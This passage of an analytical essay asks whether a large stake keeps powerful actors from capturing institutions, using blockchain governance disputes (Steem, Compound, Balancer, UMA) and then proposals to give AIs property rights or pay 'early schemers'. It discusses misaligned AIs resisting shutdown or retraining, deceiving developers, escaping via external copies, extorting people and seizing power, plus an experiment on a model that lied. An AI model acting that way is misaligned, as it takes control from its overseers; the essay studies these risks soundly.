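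Ownership isn't random either, so these comparisons may not show the effect of a larger stake. La Porta and colleagues argue that ownership outside the United States is very stable and depends mainly on a company's history. When they compared owners only within the same country, larger stakes still went with higher values, though the evidence was weaker. But a family might keep a large stake in a company because it expects the company to do well, in which case the company's prospects would explain both the stake and the high share price.

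## Large token holders who used their power and stayed

The largest holder of a blockchain's coins has to worry that the other owners may leave together and carry on without it. They can sometimes do this because the blockchain's records and software are public and anyone may start a second copy. A company's controlling family doesn't have this worry, because shareholders who distrust the family can sell their shares but can't take part of the company with them.

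### Steem and Hive

Steem was the blockchain behind Steemit, a blogging platform. Its coin holders elected 20 "witnesses", who added the blocks and chose which version of the rules to run. Steemit's founders had kept a large number of coins from the early days, enough to decide many elections. The crypto news site ForkLog reports that the Steemit company had promised to use these coins only to develop Steem and had never voted with them.

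On 14 February 2020, Steemit's chairman announced the company's sale to Justin Sun, the founder of Tron. The sale included the company's Steem coins, which the Knight First Amendment Institute puts at 20% of all those in circulation. The institute says users feared that Sun would eventually move Steemit to Tron.

The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that on 24 February the Steem community changed the software so that Sun's coins could no longer vote. A week later, the exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex voted on Sun's side, largely with their customers' deposits. Their votes were enough to reverse the change and replace the witnesses with 20 of Sun's choosing.

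Li, Xu and colleagues reconstructed the votes from Steem's records in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* and called the episode a takeover. Sun said he had never meant to take over the network. In a statement quoted by ForkLog, he said he wanted to protect "the sanctity of private property" from witnesses he called malicious hackers. Huobi and Binance denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Some of Steemit's own staff resigned, including its lead blockchain developer.

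Sun had a point, because he had bought the coins and the community froze them before he had voted with them. The freeze looks about as much like capture as his response does.

Later in March, Sun's opponents copied Steem's records to a new blockchain, Hive. Other users' balances carried over, but the coins Sun had acquired when he bought Steemit did not. Many longtime users moved to Hive, and Steem lost much of its community. Sun still had the company and about a fifth of Steem's coins. A later change to Steem's rules took coins from people who had helped create Hive. They called it theft, and Steemit accused them of betraying the other holders.

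### How a fork reaches the stake

A *fork* splits a blockchain in two. An example with invented numbers shows why a fork threatens a large holder more than an ordinary fall in price does.

Suppose there are 100 million coins at $1 each, and the largest holder, who has 20 million, takes control of the system. Users start a fork that leaves this holder out, and 60% of the system's value moves to it. The old coins fall to 40 cents, so the holder's $20 million stake shrinks to $8 million. The other users keep their old coins and also receive the fork's 80 million coins, which are worth $60 million in total, or 75 cents each. One of them who had 1,000 coins worth $1,000 now has $1,150. The $12 million that the largest holder lost went to the other holders.

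In the condition for capture to pay, d is then 60% for the holder, while the other users lose nothing. This makes their threat to fork easier to believe than a threat to ruin the captured system, which would ruin them too. They may even come out ahead by forking. A fork affects the holder much as slashing would, except that nobody has to prove that the holder broke a rule.

The example optimistically assumes that a split destroys no value. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* notes that splits can reduce a blockchain's value and security, and cites the Bitcoin and Ethereum splits. With the old coins at 40 cents, the other users gain only if the fork is worth more than $48 million.

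If the other users do gain by excluding a large holder, they would gain even when that holder had done nothing wrong. Presumably they hold back because few people would put money into a blockchain that removes its largest holder whenever that suits the others. A large stake is therefore at risk from the other users, just as their coins are at risk from its owner. A holder who expects a fork or a freeze has a reason to use its votes while it still can. On Steem, the freeze came ten days after the sale and the takeover came seven days after the freeze. Freezing Sun's stake may have provoked the takeover it was meant to prevent.

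Forks also work only for what a blockchain's own records contain. Steem's users could copy their posts and balances. A lending DAO's users could copy its program, but the copy would start with no deposits, because a dollar stablecoin cannot be in two places at once. Holders of the DAO's governance token therefore have to either stay and fight or sell.

### Compound and Humpy

In 2024, large token holders at Compound, the lending DAO whose token is COMP, stayed and fought a pseudonymous investor called Humpy, who led a group known as the Golden Boys. *Web3 Security Auditor's 2024 Rewind*, by Gingu, Lei and Ipsen, describes three proposals from the group. In May the group asked for 92,000 COMP from the treasury to invest in its own product, goldCOMP, which was supposed to earn a return for COMP holders. Voters rejected this. In July the group asked for the same amount through a program called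 a Trust Setup, and lost again. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) records 118,530 votes for and 578,660 against.

The third proposal, nine days after the second, asked for 499,000 COMP, about 5% of the total supply. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that it passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

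*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* traced 29 wallets that it attributes to the attackers. Over four months, these wallets received about 564,000 COMP from exchanges and borrowed another 118,000. The total almost exactly matches the number of votes in favour, so the proposal seems to have had hardly any other supporters. Members of Compound's forum had suspected a holding of only about 325,000 COMP, and they had little chance to discover the rest because 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes.

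Humpy denied trying to steal anything, and said the Trust Setup "doesn't permit stealing/diverting of funds". The trading firm Wintermute, which took part in Compound's governance, replied that only the Golden Boys could order a withdrawal, through their wallet, so the DAO would have to trust them to return the money. Humpy had named Ogle as one of the people controlling that wallet, but Ogle had not known about the vote. Judging from earlier dealings, Ogle thought the group was self-serving but well-meaning, and guessed that it planned to make money for everybody, including itself.

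The voting power of the 499,000 COMP, which the proposal assigned to the group, may have mattered more than the tokens' monetary value. Together with the votes the wallets already had, it would have made nearly 1.2 million votes, almost twice as many as the opposition had just gathered. Gingu and colleagues thought this could have given the group control of Compound.

### Whether the price would have stopped a theft at Compound

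Compound is a better test of the deterrence argument than BonkDAO because premise 2, that the stake is worth more than what its holder could take, was true in its case. Not counting borrowed tokens, the 29 wallets held about $27 million of COMP at $48 a token, slightly more than the $24 million they asked for.

If Humpy's critics were right and the group meant to keep everything, it would have had about 1.06 million COMP, worth $51 million before any fall in price. The price would have had to fall by about 47% to leave the group with less than the $27 million it started with. It fell by nearly 7% after the vote, which cost the group about $2 million on paper, but soon recovered.

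A stake worth more than the amount to be taken would have been a poor deterrent here. This may be partly because traders didn't expect the proposal to pass, or believed Humpy's account of it. An actual theft might have hurt the price much more.

The other holders made a better threat by drafting Proposal 290, which would have moved the power to carry out decisions to a wallet run by trusted community members. The Defiant reports that if Humpy didn't cancel the winning proposal by the end of 29 July, the community would use that wallet to install new voting software that stripped Humpy's side of its power. Humpy missed the first deadline but agreed to the terms and cancelled the proposal.

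In return, the DAO took up a plan to pay 30% of the lending program's reserves each year to people who locked up their COMP. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) says that the DAO itself would control this product. The product was already on Compound's list of plans, according to Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce*, so the DAO conceded little.

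The winning proposal would have given Humpy's group sole control of the $24 million. Under the truce, the group would instead receive the same payment per token as anyone else who locked up COMP. If every holder locked up their tokens, its share would be under 6%. The group kept its tokens and its votes. Compound later gave a trusted party the power to cancel harmful proposals.

### Humpy at Balancer

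Humpy had done better two years earlier at Balancer, a DAO that runs a token exchange. People had to lock up tokens to vote there, and they got more votes if they locked them up for longer.

Balancer regularly gave newly created tokens, called BAL, to people who put money into its trading pools, and voters decided which pools got them. Dotan and colleagues describe how a token holder called Humpy acquired 35% of the locked votes, set up a pool with a 10% trading fee, and voted to send the rewards there. Humpy collected BAL worth $1.8 million this way, while the pool brought Balancer $17,000 in revenue over the same period.

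Other members changed the rules to stop this, but Humpy moved to another pool and did much the same thing. After months of competing proposals, the two sides signed what they called a peace treaty, which gave Humpy control over 17.5% of all future BAL rewards. Dotan and colleagues regard the treaty as a permanent surrender of power to an attacker.

The lock kept Humpy invested, as intended, but Humpy could still take the rewards week after week without selling anything. Humpy had no reason to wreck Balancer, since the rewards were worth something only while people wanted BAL. Olson's stationary bandit behaves the same way, and the lock reinforced this behavior by making it harder for Humpy to leave.

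### UMA and the Ukraine minerals market

UMA sells a service that openly relies on the deterrence argument. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, uses UMA to decide who has won. Anyone can propose a result by putting down a deposit, and the result stands if nobody objects within a set time. Disputed results go to a vote of people who have locked up UMA tokens. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed, and that UMA's design is meant to make buying enough votes cost more than an attacker could earn from a false result. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News in 2025 that "if it's a broken or manipulated system, the UMA token becomes worthless".

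In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. People had traded about $7 million in it. Someone proposed resolving it as "yes" when no deal existed. Others disputed the proposal, but UMA's voters confirmed it.

Attention turned to a wallet named BornTooLate.eth, which voted yes. *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), a CoinDesk report, found that it held about 1.3 million UMA and was one of the five largest voters. Its owner had spent more than $2 million buying UMA over more than a year. The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* mentions an allegation that a single actor had about 25% of the voting power. That share is hard to reconcile with the wallet's holdings. *On the Centralization of Governance Power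 in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* puts the amount of locked UMA at about 33 million in September 2025, and 1.3 million is only 4% of that. The higher figure must include other wallets or be a share of only the votes cast.

UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack and said the system had worked as intended. Polymarket said the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules. It still refused refunds, because it did not consider this a market failure, and promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat.

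Greed is a poor explanation for the vote. The most that anyone won in this market was about $55,000. Even if BornTooLate.eth's owner won that much, their stake in UMA was worth more than 35 times as much, so a 3% fall in UMA's price would have cancelled the gain. The owner still voted for a result that was factually wrong. They may have misread the question or expected yes to win anyway.

That second possibility comes from UMA's penalties. UMA fines voters on the losing side, and because it has no independent measure of the truth, it treats the winning answer as correct. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, explain that a voter therefore does best by guessing what the majority will say. That is usually the truth, because it is the obvious answer to settle on. But if voters expect a few large holders to vote for a false answer,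 honesty costs them money. The fine that is supposed to deter a dishonest large holder then falls on the people who vote against it. Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest wallets had 45.6% of UMA's votes, and the 13 largest had over 65%, enough to pass a result.

The small sums also make this an easy case for the deterrence argument. If a false result lowered the price of UMA by 20%, a holder with $2 million would lose $400,000. That should deter a $55,000 fraud, but not one that brings in $1 million. Some disputes involve far more money, such as a $120 million Polymarket dispute from two months earlier that DL News mentions. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes UMA because the loss from a fall in the token's price isn't tied to what a voter can gain in a particular market and doesn't compensate the people who were cheated.

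Liu and colleagues would require voters to put up deposits at least as large as the possible gain in each disputed market. Anyone who thought the vote was wrong could appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take the deposits of anyone who voted for a false result. In simulations using past Polymarket disputes, with a middle estimate of the work involved, paying voters enough to take part cost at most about $120 in 99% of the markets the system accepted. But the reviewer makes the final decision, and people need some reason to trust the reviewer other than a stake in UMA.

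### Holders who left their votes unused

Some large token holders have chosen not to vote. Steemit's founders never voted with their coins in the years before they sold them. Because they had only promised not to vote and the coins kept their voting power, this restraint ended when they sold.

In October 2022, Binance moved some of its customers' UNI, Uniswap's token, between two of its wallets and accidentally gained the votes of 13 million UNI, almost a third of Uniswap's quorum. Dotan and colleagues note that Binance could have voted with them but didn't. The tokens belonged to customers, so fear for the value of its own stake doesn't explain why it didn't vote. But its exchange business depended on customers' trust, and it had already had to back down once over Steem.

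Dotan and colleagues also looked at the 600 largest holders of AAVE, the token of the lending DAO Aave. The largest was the DAO's own reserve, which had voted only once by 2023, on a proposal that lowered the quorum for changes to the voting system. None of the holders in these three cases permanently gave up its power to vote.

### What limited the holders who acted

The size of the stake doesn't seem to have limited how much these holders tried to take. After buying more tokens, Humpy's group asked for five times as much COMP in its third proposal as in its first two. At Balancer, Humpy kept collecting rewards until the other members changed the rules, then found another way to collect them.

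Their stakes may have affected how these holders used their power. None of these holders emptied a treasury and left, as BonkDAO's attacker did. Sun claimed to be defending property, and Humpy offered an investment product and later settled for a share of the rewards. Both had reason to keep the system running, because most of what they owned or hoped to get was in its tokens. Fear of the law could also explain their restraint, at least for Sun, whose identity was public.

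Interests outside the system can also outweigh a stake in it. Steem's users worried about Sun because he owned Tron. Dotan and colleagues link one of the short-term holders they found at Aave to Terraform Labs, the company behind the stablecoin UST. In March 2022, two months before UST collapsed, that holder's wallet cast nearly half of the votes for a proposal to add UST to Aave's lending program.

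These cases are few, two involve the same investor, and all became known through public quarrels. Like the counts of attacks on DAOs, they cannot show how often a large stake restrains its owner.

These cases suggest that a threat works better when it targets the holder and comes in time. Humpy gave way at Compound within about two days, when the other members were ready to remove the group's power and could do so without hurting themselves. Balancer's members had no such means and ended up paying. Steem's users did have a way out that hurt Sun badly, but they built Hive only after he had taken control, so he could not have known beforehand how many would leave.

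## Whether AI systems would keep to institutions they profit from

Humpy backed down at Compound because the other token holders could take away the group's votes. People may not always be able to take power away from an AI system. Some writers argue that a very capable AI would respect human institutions anyway, because it would own property that depended on them.

In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compared choosing what kind of robots to build with choosing a country to live in. Someone forced to emigrate would look for productive, law-abiding neighbours and wouldn't care much how they answered a survey about their values. Once robots are far more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably among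 such robots if the robots used the same law with people as among themselves.

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, applies similar reasoning to a *misaligned* AI, meaning one with goals that people don't share, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If the AI can't own anything and people can delete it at will, its best chance of getting paperclips may be to deceive people or escape. If it can own property, it can take a job and buy paperclips. Barnett argues that an AI of roughly human ability would then do better by working than by stealing, because people could deactivate it for stealing.

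None of this requires an AI to be conscious. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who says that AIs only have to act as though they can make deals. In this sense, an AI "wants" money if the prospect of payment changes what it does.

### From one conflict to many trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the problem as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting down or retraining an AI, and an AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are only illustrative.

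| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Salib and Goldstein expect this conflict by default because the law treats AIs as property. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the AI has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. The expected penalty, F, is then close to zero in the condition for capture to be worthwhile.

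Humans and AI systems can't secure peace by signing a treaty, because if one side broke it and destroyed the other, the victims couldn't sue and there might be no court to hear the case. But the two sides could make small contracts that courts could enforce, such as trading computing power for a vaccine.

| What happens in one trade | Without a contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
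| Neither side delivers | 1 each | 1 each |
| One side delivers and the other cheats | 0 for the honest side, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| Both sides deliver | 3 each | 3 each |

With a contract, each side always does better by delivering. A successful attack yields 5,000 once, while a trade earns each side 3 but can be repeated, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

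### How much the future has to matter

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, saying in a footnote that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if an AI discounts the future heavily enough, no number of trades will deter it from attacking. By the formula for repeated dealings, a gain of 3 per trade forever is worth 3/(1 − k), where k is the value today of a dollar due at the next trade. If k is 0.999, all future trade is worth 3,000 and the AI does better by attacking. It refrains only if k is above 0.9994.

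If the two sides trade every day, the AI would prefer trade even if it valued a dollar due next year at just over 80 cents. If they trade once a year, it would have to value that dollar at more than 99.94 cents to prefer trade. The payoffs are invented, so neither figure is a forecast, but they show that the deterrent depends on how much an AI earns each year compared with what it could seize. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has little future income to protect, like one of Olson's insecure rulers.

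Fear can also cause a conflict that neither side wants. Suppose future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, but a side that keeps trading gets nothing if the other attacks. With these payoffs, a side should attack first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than half. If trade is worth 10,000, it should keep trading unless that chance is above about 83%. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would also help prevent this kind of conflict, by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

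They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is better evidence than most on the effect of a stake, because the researchers assigned stakes at random. But no single voter could have seized control, so the trial doesn't show how a stake affects someone who could.

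### Power without a stake

AI agents often work with someone else's money and permissions. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments from an account with $10 million in it. The agent can spend the money but owns none of it, so premise 1, that whoever can capture the system holds a large stake in it, is false. A delegate who votes with other people's tokens is in a similar position, and so was Beanstalk's attacker, who voted with borrowed money.

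Property rights would let an AI agent build up a stake, but its power wouldn't depend on that stake. An agent with $1,000 in savings could still control a $10 million account. Token voting is at least meant to tie power to stake.

An AI might also not keep much of what it earns. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property could demand wages, so companies would need AIs that willingly paid them enough to cover the cost of training and running the AIs. This would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Assadi has a professional interest in the subject as chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs (AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026).

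A misaligned AI pretending to be aligned would have to hand over its wages too, so the AI most in need of a deterrent would have very little to lose.

It is also unclear who would own the stake when a developer runs a million copies of the same AI. Money in a shared account is a stake for all the copies if they have the same goal, but if their goals differ, a copy that misbehaves may lose only its own small share. Transformer points out that nobody knows whether a deal made with the copy in one chat would bind the copies in others.

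### How much an AI would have to own

In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, humans and AIs each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% of today's resources on average from fighting, so it should prefer any peaceful deal that gives it more.

The same calculation gives the share an AI must already own before it has a reason to keep the peace. This assumes that the loser gets nothing and that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount.

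| AI's chance of winning | Share it must own if war destroys 20% | Share it must own if war destroys 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 40% | 49% |
| 100% | 80% | 98% |

If an AI owns 30% of everything, and a war would destroy 20% and leave the rest to the winner, the AI's stake deters it from war only while its chance of winning is below 37.5%. As the AI becomes more powerful, it takes a larger stake to deter it. Premise 2, that the stake is worth more than what the AI could expect to take, can therefore become false even while the AI is getting richer.

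Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an arbitrarily powerful AI. But they think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it could ignore what it would lose in a war. It would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything useful, and it would need to win before the losers could destroy their own property out of spite. They also mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. This would strengthen the deterrent, but the system might go off by mistake.

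### Whether people would have anything to sell

Future trade with people adds to an AI's stake only if people have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein rely here on *comparative advantage*. Alice is a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, even though Betty is slower, because Alice can earn $500 from legal work in the half hour she saves. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its computers while it does something more valuable.

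Alice hires Betty because her own time is limited, but an AI can copy itself to get more work done. Human work keeps its value only if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, limits how much work AIs can do. Salib and Goldstein agree that the rights they propose would do little good once people had no comparative advantage left.

A second problem is that comparative advantage only shows that trading with people beats leaving them alone, and an AI may also be able to take what they have. Suppose a person's work is worth $100 a day to an AI, which pays them $60 and so gains $40. If the AI could make $150 a day from the person's land and electricity, it would do better to take them, unless doing so was expensive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, is among those who doubt that very powerful AIs would need to trade with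 people.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, begins with much the same worry. It then points out that the comparison involves only one AI and one person. With many owners, an AI also has to consider how the others will react to a theft.

### Successors as a hedge

A token holder can hedge with a short position, and an AI's closest equivalent may be another AI that will keep pursuing the same goal. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips expects the next model to want them too. If people catch the first AI stealing and delete it, it loses everything it owns, but there may still be almost as many paperclips in the end. The first AI therefore has little exposure despite its stake, so premise 3, that the holder cannot shed the risk before the loss arrives, is false.

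Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers three ways a later AI might serve an earlier one's goals. The later AI might happen to have similar goals, the earlier AI might secretly influence the later one's training, or the later AI might reward the earlier one for having helped it gain power. Redwood Research doubts that any of these is very promising for the earlier AI. Separately trained AIs could easily end up with different goals, and an AI that cares only about itself gains nothing from a successor. If the developer failed to give an AI the intended goals, the AI would probably also struggle to pass its own goals on to a successor, especially in secret. Developers could make successors less reliable for the earlier AI by deliberately changing the training data between models.

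A copy running on a computer outside the developer's control would be a better hedge, because it would start with exactly the same goals.

Some AIs might profit from damage to the system, as a short seller does. A commenter on Barnett's essay notes that AIs don't get sick, so an AI could come out of a pandemic with a larger share of the world's wealth. It might gain by starting one if it had a good chance of not getting caught.

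### A property system without people

If AIs hold their wealth under the same property law as people, they can't abolish that law without endangering what they own. But they might keep the law for themselves and exclude people from it, so premise 4, that capture destroys the stake's value, may support Hanson's view less than it first seems to.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives two reasons why robbing a minority would be hard. Anyone who wants to do it has to recruit a majority, and each person they approach might report the plan. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so members of the majority have to worry that they will be in the next minority.

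Assadi's argument rests mainly on the second reason, so it doesn't depend on human work having any value. Alaska has about $1 trillion in wealth, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't take it mainly because nobody in the country would feel their property was safe afterwards.

Suppose ten groups of AIs each own 9% of everything and people own the other 10%. If the AIs take the people's property and divide it equally, each group has 10%. But if this sets a precedent that gives each group more than a 10% chance of later being robbed of everything, each group ends up with less than its original 9% on average. If people instead own half of everything, each group goes from 5% to 10%, so only a risk above 50% would deter it. Fear of setting a precedent therefore protects people's property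 better when their share is small.

This calculation leaves out the work and investment that a robbery would probably discourage, which strengthens the deterrent. It also leaves out the share of the loot that a group might get if it escaped the next robbery, which weakens the deterrent.

History gives mixed evidence on whether robbing one group frightens the others. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and seized their assets. Lenders couldn't recover what an imprisoned merchant owed them, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general, which hurt many people the Inquisition hadn't targeted.

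The United States seems to have removed the Cherokees from their land without making white landowners fear for their own property. Assadi argues that the removal hurt the United States, because other tribes, who were also potential victims, took American offers less seriously afterwards and the wars with them got worse. But Assadi does not suggest that white landowners felt threatened too.

Assadi's most dramatic example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and eliminated private trade. The economy collapsed. The example shows the effect of attacking nearly all private property, not of taking it only from a group that everyone else can easily tell apart from themselves.

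*Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies the same weakness. If the victims are clearly distinct from everyone else, the others can treat the robbery as a special case. Steem's users distinguished Justin Sun's coins from everyone else's in this way, and many moved to Hive, apparently without worrying much that they would be excluded next. The distinction between humans and AIs would be at least as clear.

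In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends making the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent and using the same institutions to keep the peace on both sides. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* adds that separate laws would make the distinction sharper, while a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would make it less clear.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property but deny them full privacy and the rights to improve themselves and copy themselves freely. These limits should slow the growth of AIs' power and make it easier to measure. But they also give AIs and people different legal rights, which may make it easier to imagine a system that protects only one of the two groups.

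Assadi thinks the argument fails if a single AI becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, because it then has no other owners to worry about. Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without more chips, at 5% to 10%. The argument also fails if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property law to prevent conflict among themselves, but Assadi doubts this because even rational AIs could hide information from each other and break promises.

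People could also lose out even if AIs stole nothing from them. Kulveit and others argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people may lose influence as companies and governments come to depend less on human workers and taxpayers. AIs might follow every rule while the rules changed to suit them. An AI's stake would give it a reason to keep the institutions running, but not to make sure they benefit people.

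### Deals that fail when power shifts

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational enemies ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. Redwood Research summarises three answers: the two sides may hide their strength or willingness to fight, they may want something they can't divide, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal (the *commitment problem*). Salib and Goldstein borrow their approach from this literature, including Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

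A deal that suits both sides now can fail because one of them expects to be much stronger later. Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide, and a war would destroy 20 of them. The AI has a 50% chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance next year.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected result from war | 40 | 72 |
| Humans' expected result from war | 40 | 8 |
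| What humans could keep in a peaceful deal | 40 to 60 | 8 to 28 |

Both sides would gain this year from agreeing to take 50 each. But next year the AI could expect 72 from war, so it would demand a new deal that left people with 28 at most. If people foresee this, they do better by attacking now, which gives them 40 on average. Both sides would prefer a permanent 50-50 split, but the AI has no way to guarantee that it won't ask for more later.

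In this example, a deal could survive if the AI's chance of winning rose no higher than 75%, because people could then still keep 40. Slower growth in AI's power would therefore help, and so would anything that made a later war more destructive. Conversely, an AI that expects people to get better at controlling it has a reason to attack while it still has a chance.

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this kind of bargaining model to AI with broadly human abilities. Goldstein argues that commitment problems are especially likely between AI and humanity, and that information failures are too, because AI's capabilities are hard to measure and its inner workings are hard to interpret. This is more pessimistic than the trading game, in which the payoffs never change.

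Even a deal that avoids a war may be bad for people. The commenter on Barnett's essay objects that such a deal can amount to extortion. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic in return for enough money to double its wealth. People would rather pay than suffer the pandemic, so both sides would be better off than if it were released, but the AI could come back five minutes later with a larger demand. In the numerical example, people might keep as little as 8 units next year even without any fighting. The AI would then be like Olson's stationary bandit, keeping the system going and taking most of what it produces.

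In the discussion below the essay, Barnett replies that antisocial strategies usually fail because societies have developed ways to punish them. That may be true of AIs of roughly human ability, but in that case the expected penalty deters them, and the penalty depends on someone being strong enough to impose it.

### Paying AIs before they become powerful

Redwood Research proposes making deals with misaligned AIs while they are still weak. It calls them "early schemers", meaning AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. An AI with so little to gain from a takeover should accept a deal that offers much less than a powerful AI would demand.

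The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it was misaligned, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research compares this arrangement to owning equity in a future that people control. The AI would have a reason to help prevent another AI from taking over, because it would lose its payment if that happened.

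For a promised stake to deter an AI, the AI would have to believe that people would keep the promise. Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* shows how quickly doubt reduces the value of an offer. Suppose people sincerely promise an AI half of all future resources, but there is only a 50% chance that they will deliver. The AI might halve the value again because it can't be sure that the evidence it sees is genuine. The offer is then worth 12.5% of all resources, so Finnveden suggests that it might deter the AI from attempting a takeover that had a 10% chance of success.

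Developers have made the trust problem worse by testing AIs in fake situations. Pan told Transformer that AIs would be wary of deals because developers have a strong incentive to trick them into revealing misalignment. Redwood Research hopes a foundation would be easier to trust than an AI company. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests focusing on deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, so the AI doesn't have to rely on a long-term promise.

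But a short deal gives the AI less of a stake in the future. Once people have paid it in full, it loses nothing from that deal by turning against them. A payment that stays in the foundation for years would be harder for the AI to trust but a better deterrent.

Finnveden also roughly estimated that if a leading AI company promised 10% of its equity for payments to AIs, the chance of an AI takeover would fall by about 0.14 percentage points. The estimate multiplies several guesses, such as a 15% chance that the promise would win over a particular AI, and Finnveden warns against taking the numbers at face value. Even a reduction this small might justify the cost if a takeover would mean that people lose control permanently.

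Payments could also backfire. Transformer gives the example of a company that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed. An AI could make money by scheming, keeping the evidence and selling it later.

### What a stake is worth to an AI

Premise 5 is that the holder decides by the value of the stake. Finnveden shows how much the stake's deterrent effect depends on what the AI wants. If an AI values every additional unit of resources equally, a guaranteed 1% of everything deters only takeover attempts with less than a 1% chance of success. Another AI might be so satisfied with even a tiny, secure share that it would risk losing it only for a better-than-even chance of getting everything.

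Some AIs might be easy to satisfy. Transformer reports anecdotes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, draws fractals when users let it choose what to do. But Finnveden points out that an AI that would be satisfied with a millionth of the universe's resources could probably expect grateful people to give it that much anyway, so promising it that share in advance might not change much.

People may also be able to take advantage of disagreements between AIs. Suppose 20 AIs could take over together, each cares only about its own power, and each has an equal chance of ending up in charge. Each can then expect 5% of everything. People could try to stop the plot by offering a larger share to the first AI that reports it. If the AIs discounted the promise as heavily as in Finnveden's example, the offer would have to be more than 20%, which is still much less than the total people would have to offer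 to win over all 20.

A stake can't deter an AI whose goals conflict with the institution itself. Barnett gives the example of an AI that values stealing for its own sake, and thinks such AIs would be rare. The commenter replies that ordinary goals can be dangerous enough. An AI that wants paperclips can get some without owning property, more by owning it, and perhaps more still by owning it and also breaking the law without getting caught.

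Researchers have begun to test whether payment affects what AIs do. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus, an older model, would stop lying to them if it had the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money had no more effect than the chance to take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of AI models.

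The experiment suggests that being able to object can matter more to an AI than money, at least for that model and those sums. It doesn't test the deterrence argument, because Claude had no share in an institution it could also rob. A better test would give AI agents shares of different sizes in a common fund, let them vote on who gets the money, and see whether the agents with the largest shares were the least likely to steal from it.

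## Whether a dominant AI lab would keep to institutions it profits from

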